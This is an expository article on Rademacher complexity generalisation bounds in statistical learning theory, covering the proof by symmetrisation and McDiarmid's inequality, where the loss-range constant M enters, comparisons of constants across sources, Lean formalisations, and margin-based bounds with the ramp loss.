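# Rademacher complexity generalisation bounds and the loss-range constant

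## What a generalisation bound promises, and the terms it uses

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an inequality that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than it did on its training data. Rademacher complexity bounds, one family of such inequalities, add two quantities to the model's average loss on the training data. The first measures how rich the set of candidate models was. The second allows for an unrepresentative training sample and is proportional to M, the width of the interval in which the loss lies. The theory developed between the 1960s and the early 2000s, and much of the later interest in it comes from large neural networks, which predict far better than these bounds usually guarantee.

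An engineer trains a classifier on 10,000 labelled photographs, finds that it mislabels 2% of them, and wants to know how often it will mislabel new ones. Normally the engineer would hold back some labelled photographs and test on those. Without such a test set, the engineer has only the 2% to go on, and that figure is suspect because the training procedure picked this classifier for its low error on the same photographs.

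### Losses and classes

The sample S consists of n training examples z₁, …, zₙ. Each example is a pair z = (x, y), here a photograph and its correct label, and all of them come independently from one distribution that nobody knows. A loss ℓ(h, z) is a number that measures how badly model h does on example z. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is simply an error rate. Two averages matter:

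training loss: L_S(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, zᵢ)

test loss: L(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h, z) for a fresh example z from the same distribution

Many authors call training loss the empirical risk and test loss the population risk. Test loss in this sense depends on the model and the distribution, and a finite test set only estimates it. The generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss.

The model class H is the set of models that the engineer allows before seeing the data. If each member is specified by d real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network with a fixed architecture, H is a parametric class. Each model h defines a function that maps an example z to the loss of h on z, and these functions form the loss class G. The bound is a theorem about G because it compares only averages of losses. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) set up the problem this way in *Deep learning*.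 They assume that the pairs (x, y) are independent and share a distribution, but they don't assume any particular relationship between x and y.

### A model fixed in advance

For a single model that someone wrote down before collecting the sample, the answer has been available since 1963. The losses of that model on the n examples are independent random numbers in an interval of width M, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such numbers strays from its expected value. In the general form that Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues (2018) give in *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, each variable may have its own range. With one common range M it becomes

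P( L(h) − L_S(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2nt² / M² ).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 photographs, 0-1 loss (so M = 1) and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.012. A training error of 2% would mean a test error of at most about 3.2%. This would answer the engineer's question if the classifier had been fixed before the photographs were collected.

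### What goes wrong when the data choose the model

A classifier that labels every example by tossing a coin has a test error of 50%. We could score 1,000 of these classifiers on the same 100 examples and keep the best. The number each labels correctly follows a binomial distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The best typically labels about 66 correctly, so its training error is around 34%. Adding Hoeffding's allowance of 0.122, for n = 100 and δ = 0.05, would cap its test error at about 46%, which is wrong because its test error is still 50%.

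The inequality also fails almost every time it is applied to the best scorer among the 1,000 coin-tossers. For one coin-tosser, it fails only when 63 or more labels are right, which has a probability of about 0.6%, well below the 5% allowed. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets that many right is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and whenever one does, the best scorer does too. Abu-Mostafa (2012) makes the same point with coins in *Is Learning Feasible?*. One fair coin shows ten heads in ten tosses about 0.1% of the time, but among 1,000 coins, it is more likely than not that at least one will.

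Hoeffding's inequality covers a model chosen independently of the sample, so it does not cover a model trained on that sample. As Bartlett and colleagues put it, the training loss of a model chosen with the data is a biased estimate of its test loss.

The standard fix is to bound the largest gap between training and test loss across all models in H, rather than the gap for one model. If the two losses are close for every model in H at the same time, a property known as uniform convergence, then they are close for whichever model the training procedure returns, however it chose that model. When H contains N models, the chance that any of the N inequalities fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so it is enough to apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with δ/N in place of δ. For the coin-tossers, this raises the allowance from 0.122 to 0.223 and the cap on the winner's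 test error to roughly 56%, which is above the true value of 50%. The allowance depends on N only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the number of models increases.

But a class with real-valued parameters has infinitely many members, which makes the sum useless. For some infinite classes, no useful bound exists. Daskalakis and colleagues consider the class of all functions from the unit interval to itself, with examples drawn uniformly from the interval. However large the sample, this class contains a function that equals 1 on the sample points and 0 everywhere else, so its sample average is 1 and its true average is 0. The counterpart in learning is a model that memorises its training labels and gets everything else wrong.

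Uniform convergence does hold for some infinite classes. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) compares two infinite families, the rays x ≤ a on the real line and the open subsets of an interval. On r sample points, the rays can pick out at most r + 1 different subsets, while the open sets can pick out all 2ʳ, and uniform convergence holds for the rays whatever the distribution. A class should therefore be measured by how freely its functions can vary on a finite sample rather than by how many functions it contains.

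### Rademacher complexity

One way to measure that freedom is to see how well the class can match pure noise. Attach to each example a random sign sᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a given set of signs, find the function in the loss class that agrees with them best, and then average over all 2ⁿ possible sets of signs. The result is the empirical Rademacher complexity of G on the sample S:

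R_S(G) = average over signs of the largest value, over g in G, of (1/n) Σ sᵢ g(zᵢ).

Averaging this again over samples of size n gives the expected Rademacher complexity, R_n(G). The empirical version depends only on the data in hand. The expected version depends on the unknown distribution as well. (Definitions differ between authors by a factor of 2 or an absolute value.)

The signs are random, so a class that can match them could also match any accidental pattern in the sample. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, shows that for two-class problems with 0-1 loss, finding the best match to the signs is the same computational task as training on the sample with its labels replaced by coin tosses. If the class can still reach a low error on those labels, a low error on the real ones is weak evidence that the trained classifier will do well on new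 data.

A case with two examples, z₁ and z₂, and two models, A and B, is small enough to work out by hand. Model A gets z₁ wrong and z₂ right, so its losses are (1, 0). Model B does the reverse, so its losses are (0, 1). For signs (s₁, s₂), model A scores s₁/2 and model B scores s₂/2, and we take the larger score. The table covers the four sign patterns for A alone, for A and B together, and for a class with all four possible loss patterns, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

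| Signs (s₁, s₂) | A alone | A and B | All four patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (−1, +1) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The outer columns show the extremes for 0-1 loss, which are the same for any n. A single function scores 0 because each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, interprets this to mean that a given model is equally likely to look better or worse on the sample than it is. A class that can produce every 0-1 pattern can assign a loss of 1 to each example with a plus sign and 0 to the rest. Its score is then the fraction of plus signs, which averages one half.

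### The bound

Let every loss lie in an interval of width M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every model h in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2 R_n(G) + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This form follows from two theorems in Sutherland's notes. L_S(h) is the training loss the engineer observed. The complexity term, 2R_n(G), accounts for using the data to choose among many models. It is zero for a class with one member, which leaves exactly Hoeffding's inequality. The concentration term, M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), accounts for the risk that the sample was unrepresentative. It halves when the sample grows fourfold and depends only weakly on δ. With the 10,000 photographs, cutting the allowed failure rate from 5% to 0.05% raises it from 0.012 to just under 0.02. The term is also proportional to M, the range of the loss.

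If R_n(G) were 0.01, the engineer would know that the test error is at most 2% + 2% + 1.2%, or 5.2%. If the class were rich enough to produce every 0-1 pattern on any 10,000 photographs, the complexity term alone would be 2 × 1/2 = 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound would be vacuous, meaning true but useless.

The bound can be loose even when it is not vacuous. The 1,000 coin-tossers have a Rademacher complexity of about 0.16 on 100 examples, so the bound puts the winner's test error at no more than 0.34 + 0.32 + 0.12, or 78%. The true error is 50%, and the simple sum over models gave a bound of 56%. The Rademacher bound, however, also applies to infinite classes, where that sum gives nothing. Uniform convergence arguments cannot avoid this dependence on Rademacher complexity. For losses between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues give a matching lower bound, which shows that the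 largest gap in a class shrinks to zero as n grows only if the Rademacher complexity (defined with an absolute value) does too.

The inequality rests on three conditions.

- The examples are independent and come from one distribution, which is also the distribution of the new data. Ten thousand frames from a handful of videos are not 10,000 independent photographs, and the bound offers no protection if next year's photographs come from a different kind of camera.
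- The class is fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the engineer could train a network, declare afterwards that H had contained only that network, and claim a complexity of zero. The coin-tossers show where that leads.
- The loss is bounded. If a rare example could carry an enormous loss, a sample might easily contain no such example, and the training loss would then give no hint of the danger. For 0-1 loss M is 1, while other losses need some work to find it.

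For infinite classes, the largest gap must also be a quantity that can be assigned probabilities, a technical requirement that textbooks tend to leave implicit. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy*, give sufficient conditions, chiefly that each function's value varies continuously with the parameters. They also checked their proof of the bound in the proof assistant Lean.

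The bound places no conditions on the training algorithm. This makes it very general, but also means it is no tighter for an algorithm that tends to find good models within a rich class.

### Where the bound came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had their results in draft by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. They started from Bernoulli's theorem, which shows that the observed frequency of one event approaches its probability, and asked when this happens for a whole class of events at once. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that their three-page note of 1968 already explained that such a uniform law "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". Their bound depends on the largest number of subsets that the class can pick out of any sample of a given size, so it holds for every distribution.

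Koltchinskii objected to that generality in 2001. A penalty that must cover all distributions is often far too large for the one that produced the data, whereas random signs give a penalty that can be computed from the data. Probabilists, including Koltchinskii, had used random signs since the early 1980s to simplify the Vapnik–Chervonenkis proofs, but rarely as a statistical tool. In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved general risk bounds in these terms and gave rules for bounding the complexity of decision trees, neural networks and other classes that combine simpler functions. Their theorem for two-class problems already has the concentration term in its present form, with M equal to 1.

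## Proving the bound and tracing where each constant comes from

The proof bounds the largest gap between test and training loss over the class, which is random because it depends on the sample. The first half shows that the average of this gap over samples is at most 2R_n(G), which is where the factor 2 comes from. The second half shows that the gap on any one sample rarely exceeds its average by much, and this step introduces M.

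A toy problem lets us check each inequality by hand. Suppose each example is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability. Model A gets every type 1 example wrong and every type 2 example right, and model B does the reverse, so both have a test error of 1/2. The sample contains two examples.

### The worst gap

For a sample S, define

Φ(S) = the largest value, over h in H, of L(h) − L_S(h).

An infinite class may have no model with the largest gap, in which case Φ(S) is the supremum, the smallest number that no gap exceeds. Since L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + Φ(S) for every model h, proving the theorem requires only an upper bound on Φ(S).

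In the toy problem, half of all samples contain two examples of the same type. One of the models then has a training error of 0, and the worst gap is 1/2. The other half contain one example of each type, so both models have a training error of 1/2 and the worst gap is 0. The average of Φ(S) is therefore 1/4.

### A second, imaginary sample

Test loss is awkward to handle because it depends on the unknown distribution. The standard trick is to imagine a second sample S′ = (z′₁, …, z′ₙ), drawn from the same distribution and independent of S. Nobody has to collect it, and many authors call it a ghost sample. The test loss of h is the average of L_S′(h) over all possible second samples, so

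Φ(S) = the largest value, over h, of the average over S′ of L_S′(h) − L_S(h).

Here we choose h first and average over S′ afterwards. Suppose instead that we may look at S′ before choosing h. A choice made with more information can only do better, so the average of the largest difference is at least as big as the largest average difference. Sutherland describes this as giving the optimisation a better chance to overfit. Averaging over S as well gives

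E Φ(S) ≤ E [ largest value, over h, of L_S′(h) − L_S(h) ].

For the toy problem, let k be the number of type 1 examples in S and k′ the number in S′. The difference L_S′ − L_S is (k′ − k)/2 for model A and (k − k′)/2 for model B, so the larger is |k′ − k|/2. Over the 16 equally likely patterns of types, |k′ − k| averages 3/4, so the right-hand side is 3/8, compared with 1/4 on the left.

### Random signs and the factor 2

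Written out, the difference between the two sample averages is

(1/n) Σ [ ℓ(h, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(h, zᵢ) ].

Now exchange zᵢ and z′ᵢ for some of the positions i. All the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the exchanged pair of samples is exactly as probable as the original pair. The exchange reverses the sign of term i for every model at once. It follows that, for any fixed pattern of signs s₁, …, sₙ, the average of the largest value of

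(1/n) Σ sᵢ [ ℓ(h, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(h, zᵢ) ]

is the same as it was without the signs. Since this holds for each pattern, it also holds when we choose the signs at random. In the toy problem the value stays at 3/8. The step depends on independence: with consecutive video frames, exchanging one frame and leaving its neighbour in place could produce a combination that no camera would record.

The signed sum has two parts, one for each sample. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values of its parts, because each part may now use its own best model. The part for S′ averages R_n(G) by definition. The part for S carries the signs −sᵢ, which are as random as the sᵢ, so it averages R_n(G) too. Therefore

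E Φ(S) ≤ 2R_n(G).

This argument is known as symmetrisation, and the 2 in the bound counts the two samples, real and imaginary.

In the toy problem, R_n(G) is 1/4. A sample with one example of each type has the loss patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which the earlier calculation gave 1/4. A sample with two examples of the same type has the patterns (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger score is then 1 when both signs are positive and 0 otherwise, which again averages 1/4. The chain of inequalities is 1/4 ≤ 3/8 ≤ 1/2.

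For these two models, the bound is twice the true average at every sample size. But no smaller factor would work for all classes. With examples drawn uniformly from the unit interval, the class of all functions with values 0 and 1 has a worst gap of 1, because it contains functions that memorise the sample. Its Rademacher complexity is 1/2, so the factor has to be 2.

M has not appeared so far because symmetrisation needs only finite averages, which any bounded loss has. The scale of the loss still affects the complexity term, since multiplying every loss by 10 multiplies R_n(G) by 10. But R_n(G) depends on the losses that the models incur on samples, so a very large loss that is possible but almost never occurs may hardly affect it, even though that loss sets M.

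### Replacing one example: where M enters

An average over samples is no guarantee for the one sample in hand. To see how far Φ(S) can stray from its average, replace a single example zᵢ with any other value z̃ and call the new sample S̃. The test loss of a model does not change. Its training loss changes by

[ ℓ(h, z̃) − ℓ(h, zᵢ) ] / n,

which lies between −M/n and M/n because both losses lie in an interval of width M. So every model h satisfies

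L(h) − L_S(h) ≤ L(h) − L_S̃(h) + M/n ≤ Φ(S̃) + M/n.

The right-hand side does not depend on h, so Φ(S) ≤ Φ(S̃) + M/n. The same argument with S and S̃ exchanged gives the reverse inequality. Replacing one example therefore changes the worst gap by at most M/n.

M first enters the proof at this step. In the toy problem, the change in the worst gap reaches the limit of M/n. With M = 1 and n = 2, the limit is 1/2, and replacing one of the two type 1 examples with a type 2 example lowers the worst gap from 1/2 to 0.

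LORIA's *Bounding deviations with Rademacher averages*, an online proof that keeps the range as an explicit M, uses a function that attains the supremum for this step, but such a function may not exist when the class is infinite. The version above doesn't need one because its inequality holds for every h.

The size of the class does not affect this step, because if each of a million gaps moves by at most M/n, the largest of them also moves by at most M/n. The location of the interval does not matter either, since the step uses only the difference between two losses of the same model. A loss between 3 and 4 has M = 1, as does a loss between 0 and 1. Different models could even have different intervals, as long as none is wider than M.

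### McDiarmid's inequality

The last ingredient is an inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. Let f be a function of independent random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and suppose that replacing Xᵢ alone never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then, for every t > 0,

P( f − E f ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ cᵢ² ).

If f is a plain average, this is Hoeffding's inequality. McDiarmid's version allows any function for which no single variable has much influence, and the worst gap is such a function. Each cᵢ is M/n, so Σ cᵢ² = n × M²/n² = M²/n, and

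P( Φ(S) − E Φ(S) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2nt² / M² ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives t = M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ 2R_n(G) + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

and this proves the theorem. The concentration term is no larger than for one model fixed in advance, even though Φ(S) may involve infinitely many models.

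The 2 under the square root has its own history, which Sutherland's proof of McDiarmid's inequality makes visible. Reveal the variables one at a time, and after each one recompute the expected value of f given everything known so far. This running value starts at E f and ends at f. Because the variables are independent, learning Xᵢ does not alter the distribution of those still hidden, so it can move the running value only within an interval of width cᵢ. A result known as Hoeffding's lemma covers each move: a random variable X in an interval of width c satisfies

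E exp( λ(X − E X) ) ≤ exp( λ²c² / 8 ) for every λ.

Applying the lemma n times bounds the average of exp( λ(f − E f) ) by exp( λ² Σ cᵢ² / 8 ). Markov's inequality turns this into

P( f − E f ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −λt + λ² Σ cᵢ² / 8 ).

The best choice is λ = 4t / Σ cᵢ², which makes the exponent −2t² / Σ cᵢ².

The 8 reflects the worst case for the variance. A random variable confined to an interval of width c has a variance of at most c²/4, which it reaches only when it takes each endpoint with probability 1/2, and half of c²/4 is c²/8. The concentration term is therefore the same for a loss that is nearly always close to 0.1 but could reach 10 as for one that jumps between 0 and 10. Inequalities that use the variance in place of M can be much tighter for the first kind of loss.

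### A version computable from the sample

The engineer cannot compute the expected complexity R_n(G) and would like to use the empirical complexity R_S(G) instead.

Replacing one example changes R_S(G) by at most M/n. For any fixed signs, it changes each function's score, (1/n) Σ sᵢ g(zᵢ), by at most M/n, so the largest score changes by no more than that, and neither does the average over signs. The average of R_S(G) over samples is R_n(G). McDiarmid's inequality, applied to −R_S(G), therefore shows that with probability at least 1 − δ₂

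R_n(G) ≤ R_S(G) + M √( ln(1/δ₂) / (2n) ).

The bound contains R_n(G) twice, so the substitution adds this last term twice. Allow a failure probability of δ/2 for the worst gap and δ/2 for the complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2R_S(G) + 3M √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

One of the three Ms comes from bounding the fluctuation of the worst gap, and the other two come from replacing expected complexity with empirical complexity. The 2 inside the logarithm comes from splitting δ between these two steps. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a textbook chapter, states both versions of the bound for M = 1, so no M appears in them.

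LORIA's proof finishes by multiplying the two probabilities of success. This is valid for independent events, but both events here depend on the same sample. Adding the two probabilities of failure gives the same guarantee without requiring independence.

A single use of McDiarmid's inequality does slightly better. Consider the combined quantity

Ψ(S) = Φ(S) − 2R_S(G).

Replacing one example changes Φ(S) by at most M/n and 2R_S(G) by at most 2M/n, so it changes Ψ(S) by at most 3M/n. By symmetrisation, the average of Ψ(S) is at most zero. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

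L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2R_S(G) + 3M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Only one event can fail, so the proof does not split δ. For 10,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term falls from 0.041 to 0.037. The same term is 0.012 in the bound that uses the expected complexity.

A theorem in Bartlett and Mendelson has the same pattern of constants but uses maximum discrepancy instead of Rademacher complexity. Maximum discrepancy is the largest difference, over all functions in the class, between a function's average on the first half of the sample and its average on the second half. For 0-1 loss the last term is √( 9 ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), which equals 3√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

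"Computable" here means that the formula no longer involves an unknown distribution. Bartlett and Mendelson point out that finding the function in G that best matches random signs can still be a hard optimisation problem. For most classes of interest, people bound R_S(G) from above instead of computing it.

### Translating between sources

Published versions of this theorem have constants that look incompatible, mostly because authors define complexity and describe the range of the loss differently.

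Some definitions have 2/n where others have 1/n. This doubles the complexity and halves its coefficient in the bound, so nothing of substance changes.

Putting an absolute value inside the definition can raise the complexity but never lower it, because a class can then score well by matching either the signs or their opposites. For a class containing a single model that gets every example wrong, the complexity is zero without the absolute value and about 0.8/√n with it, or 0.008 for 10,000 examples. The version without the absolute value also stays the same when we add a fixed function of z to every loss in the class, since the added part averages to zero over the signs.

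The two versions are never far apart. Suppose that |g| ≤ b for every function in G, and write R_abs for the version with the absolute value and a factor of 1/n. Then

R_S(G) ≤ R_abs ≤ 2R_S(G) + b/√n.

To prove the upper limit, we subtract one member g₀ from every function in the class. The class now contains the zero function, so its highest score against the signs and its highest score against the opposite signs are both at least zero. Each averages R_S(G), and the largest absolute score is at most their sum, so it averages at most 2R_S(G). Adding g₀ back increases this average by at most b/√n.

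Even experts mix up these conventions. Bartlett and Mendelson define complexity with 2/n and an absolute value, and state that adding a fixed function h to every function in a class increases its complexity by at most ‖h‖∞/√n, where ‖h‖∞ is the largest absolute value of h. Under their definition, the increase can be twice that. For example, on a single example point, the zero function has complexity 0 and the constant function 1 has complexity 2, but their stated bound limits the increase to 1.

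A third difference is whether the theorem bounds only how far test loss exceeds training loss, or the gap in both directions. Applying the one-sided theorem to both G and the class of negated losses, with δ/2 each time, bounds both directions and puts ln(2/δ) in the concentration term. The theorem that Sonoda and colleagues checked in Lean is two-sided but still has ln(1/δ), because they apply McDiarmid's inequality only once, to the largest absolute gap. The increase in the bound appears instead in the complexity, which they define with an absolute value.

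Finally, authors may describe the range by an interval [a, b] or by a limit |g| ≤ b. With a limit of b, the loss lies between −b and b, so replacing one example can move the worst gap by 2b/n. The concentration term of Sonoda and colleagues is b √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ). Since √(2/n) = 2/√(2n), it equals

2b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

which agrees with M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) when M = 2b. For a loss known to be nonnegative this is wasteful. The 0-1 loss satisfies |g| ≤ 1, which gives 2b = 2, although its range is only 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss repairs this, because the shifted losses satisfy |g| ≤ 1/2 and the gaps stay the same.

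The table compares the main versions of the bound. R is the complexity as each author defines it, and the last column gives the concentration term for 0-1 loss with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Source | Definition of complexity | Loss | Direction | Terms added to training loss | Concentration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutherland | 1/n, no absolute value | in [a, b] | one-sided | 2R + (b − a) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 0.012 |
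| LORIA, empirical version | 1/n, no absolute value | in an interval of width M | one-sided | 2R + 3M √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) | 0.041 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson, Theorem 5(b) | 2/n, absolute value, for the classifiers | 0-1 | one-sided | R/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 0.012 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson, Theorem 8 | 2/n, absolute value, for shifted costs | in [0, 1] | one-sided | R + √(8 ln(2/δ)/n) | 0.054 |
| Sonoda and colleagues | 1/n, absolute value | absolute value at most b | two-sided | 2R + b √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.024 |

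Theorem 5(b) of Bartlett and Mendelson has R/2 where Sutherland has 2R, a factor of four. One factor of two comes from the 2/n in their definition. The other arises because they measure the complexity of the classifiers rather than of their losses. For labels of +1 and −1, the 0-1 loss of a classifier f is (1 − y f(x))/2. The additive 1/2 drops out when we average over random signs, and so does y, because multiplying a random sign by a label leaves it random. This leaves f(x)/2, so the loss class is half as complex as the class of classifiers.

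The term √( 8 ln(2/δ) / n ) in Theorem 8 equals 4 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), four times what one might expect for a loss between 0 and 1. In that theorem the training data enter through a cost φ that is never smaller than the loss. Bartlett and Mendelson subtract φ(y, 0), the cost of predicting zero, from φ(y, f(x)) because their rule for simplifying the complexity of a transformed class requires a transformation that maps zero to zero. The shifted cost can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so changing one example can move the worst gap by up to 2/n, which contributes 2 to the factor of 4. They allow another 2 for the subtracted cost, whose sample average also differs from its expected value, and they split δ between the two events.

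Part of this is avoidable. The subtracted cost lies between 0 and 1, so an allowance of 1 would be enough for it, which would make the total 3. If the complexity is defined without an absolute value, the subtraction leaves R unchanged, so one can apply McDiarmid's inequality to the original cost and obtain √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). The larger constant comes from the choice of proof and does not mean that the more general losses of Theorem 8 are harder to control.

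Sutherland's notes also contain a similar term, (b − a) √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ), which equals 2M √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ). It belongs to a different theorem, which bounds how much worse the model with the lowest training loss is than the best model in the class. The 2M is the sum of two M's, one from bounding the worst gap and one from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the best model.

### A computer-checked proof

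Sonoda, Kasaura, Mizuno, Tsukamoto and Onda presented the Lean proof at the Interactive Theorem Proving conference in July 2026. Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from definitions and results already proved. Their code follows the route above, using symmetrisation, a bound of 2b/n on the effect of replacing one example, and a full proof of McDiarmid's inequality. It proves that the largest absolute gap exceeds 2R_abs + ε with probability at most exp( −ε²n / (2b²) ), where R_abs is averaged over samples. They also derive complexity bounds for linear predictors with limited weights, and a version of Dudley's integral, which is used to bound the complexity of infinite classes. They say an earlier formal proof by Bagnall and Stewart (2019) covered neural networks only when the parameters came from a finite set.

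The requirement that the worst gap have well-defined probabilities can fail for an uncountable class. Suppose that an example is a number drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and let A be a subset so irregular that it has no well-defined length. For each point a in A, take the function that is 0 at a and 1 everywhere else. Each function has an expected value of 1. With one observed example x, the worst gap is 1 if x lies in A and 0 if it does not. The probability of a worst gap above 1/2 would be the length of A, which does not exist.

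This cannot happen in a countable class if each function is measurable, meaning that the events it defines have probabilities. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes, then extend it to classes indexed by a separable space, which has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The standard example is the space of vectors of d real numbers, because vectors of rational numbers come arbitrarily close to all of them. If the loss on each example and the test loss both vary continuously with the parameters, the largest gap over all parameters equals the largest gap over the rational ones. This is a second use of the limit |g| ≤ b, which guarantees that the test loss is continuous when the individual losses are.

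The 0-1 loss is not continuous, because moving a classifier's weights slightly can flip the label it gives a photograph, and the loss then jumps from 0 to 1. The theorem for separable classes therefore does not directly cover the error rates of classifiers with real-valued parameters, which are the usual textbook application. An appendix to *On the Convergence of the EM Algorithm* (2016) contains a lemma that does not need continuity. It states that a supremum over real parameters is a proper random variable if the function is Borel measurable in the data and parameters jointly. (Strictly, the probability space should also be complete, so that every subset of an event of probability zero has probability zero.) The 0-1 loss of an ordinary neural network meets the measurability condition. Another option is to use outer probability, a substitute for probability that is defined for every set.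 *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces this approach through the literature on empirical processes.

In practice, these conditions don't exclude anything an engineer would train. They matter more to anyone who wants to reuse the Lean theorem, because its hypotheses must hold exactly as written.

The code has grown since the conference paper. The library's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, is titled *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*. It lists a bound that uses the empirical complexity of the observed sample. It also lists results on how far a trained model is from the best in its class. Explicit estimates for neural networks with bounded weights are still planned.

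In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) present a larger Lean library of about 30,000 lines, for which people designed the proof strategies and AI agents wrote the formal proofs. They object that Sonoda and colleagues' theorem bounds the gap over the entire class, which leads to loose rates. Their library covers localised arguments, which measure only the part of a class close to the best model and can show that the error shrinks faster as n grows. The objection applies equally to the pen-and-paper theorem, because Φ(S) is defined as the worst gap in all of H.

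## Choosing a bounded loss and finding its range

To compute a bound from the theorem, the engineer has to choose a loss and find an interval that contains it. The interval must cover the loss of every model in H on every possible example, because the proof swaps one arbitrary example for another. Sutherland states the condition in this form, and the University of Illinois' *Deep learning theory lecture notes* relax it by allowing exceptions of probability zero. The engineer can therefore determine M before collecting any data, using the definition of the loss and known limits on the outputs and labels.

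### Error rates

For 0-1 loss, M is 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, and classifiers that output +1 or −1, the complexity term also becomes simpler. The loss is then (1 − y h(x))/2, and since the constant and the label drop out against random signs, as shown earlier,

R_S(G) = R_S(H)/2,

where R_S(H) is the complexity of the classifiers' outputs. Averaging over samples and substituting into the general bound, as MLweb's *Error bounds for binary classification based on Rademacher averages* does, cancels the factor 2:

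L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + R_n(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

We can check this with models A and B from the earlier table, whose losses had a complexity of 1/4. If both examples have the label +1, A outputs (−1, +1) and B outputs (+1, −1). The better of their two scores is 0 when the random signs agree and 1 when they differ, so the complexity of the outputs is the average, 1/2.

The factor of 2 disappears because the two outputs differ by 2 while the two losses differ by only 1. If the engineer codes the outputs as 0 and 1 instead, the class of outputs has half the Rademacher complexity, the factor of 2 stays, and the bound is the same.

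In this form, the score (1/n) Σ sᵢ h(xᵢ) for any fixed signs sᵢ equals 1 minus twice the error rate of h on the sample labelled with those signs. The complexity term R_S(H) is therefore 1 minus twice the lowest error rate that the class can reach on coin-toss labels, averaged over the tosses. If that average is 40%, the term is 0.2, and if it is 10%, the term is 0.8.

### The ramp loss

Most classifiers compute a real-valued score f(x) and output its sign. Taking the sign discards the size of the score, which can make the complexity of the class too high for a useful bound even when the complexity of the scores is low. For example, a classifier with a Gaussian kernel scores a new example by its similarity to examples it has already seen. If no two examples coincide, the signs of these scores can match any labels, so the class of signs has a complexity of 1 at every sample size n. (MLweb describes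 such classes as having an infinite Rademacher average, but the average cannot exceed 1 when the outputs are +1 and −1.) MLweb shows that the complexity of the scores is at most λ/√n when the norm of the score function, a measure of how large and how wiggly it is, stays below λ.

The ramp loss makes use of this. It depends on the margin m = y f(x), which is positive when the label is correct, and on a width γ > 0:

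- ramp loss = 1 if m ≤ 0
- ramp loss = 1 − m/γ if 0 < m < γ
- ramp loss = 0 if m ≥ γ.

It lies between 0 and 1, so M = 1. Its slope is never steeper than 1/γ, so by a result known as contraction its complexity is at most 1/γ times that of the class F of score functions. It is also never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so any upper limit on the expected ramp loss is an upper limit on the test error rate. Together these give

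test error ≤ training ramp loss + (2/γ) R_n(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The complexity term is at most 0.2 for the kernel classifier with λ = 10, γ = 1 and 10,000 examples, compared with 1 for the signs.

Suppose five photographs have margins of −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The training error is 20%. With γ = 0.5, the ramp losses are 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. With γ = 1, the average rises to 0.52, but the factor in front of R_n(F) falls from 4 to 2. The Indian Institute of Science lecture notes *Margin based generalization bounds* explain that the guarantee is good when a fairly large γ still leaves the training ramp loss small. Whether such a γ exists depends on the data. The engineer must fix γ in advance or add a small extra term to the bound for choosing it later.

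Some authors replace the training ramp loss with the fraction of training examples whose margin is below γ. This fraction is easier to report, but it is never smaller than the ramp loss. In the example, it is 60% for γ = 0.5 and 80% for γ = 1.

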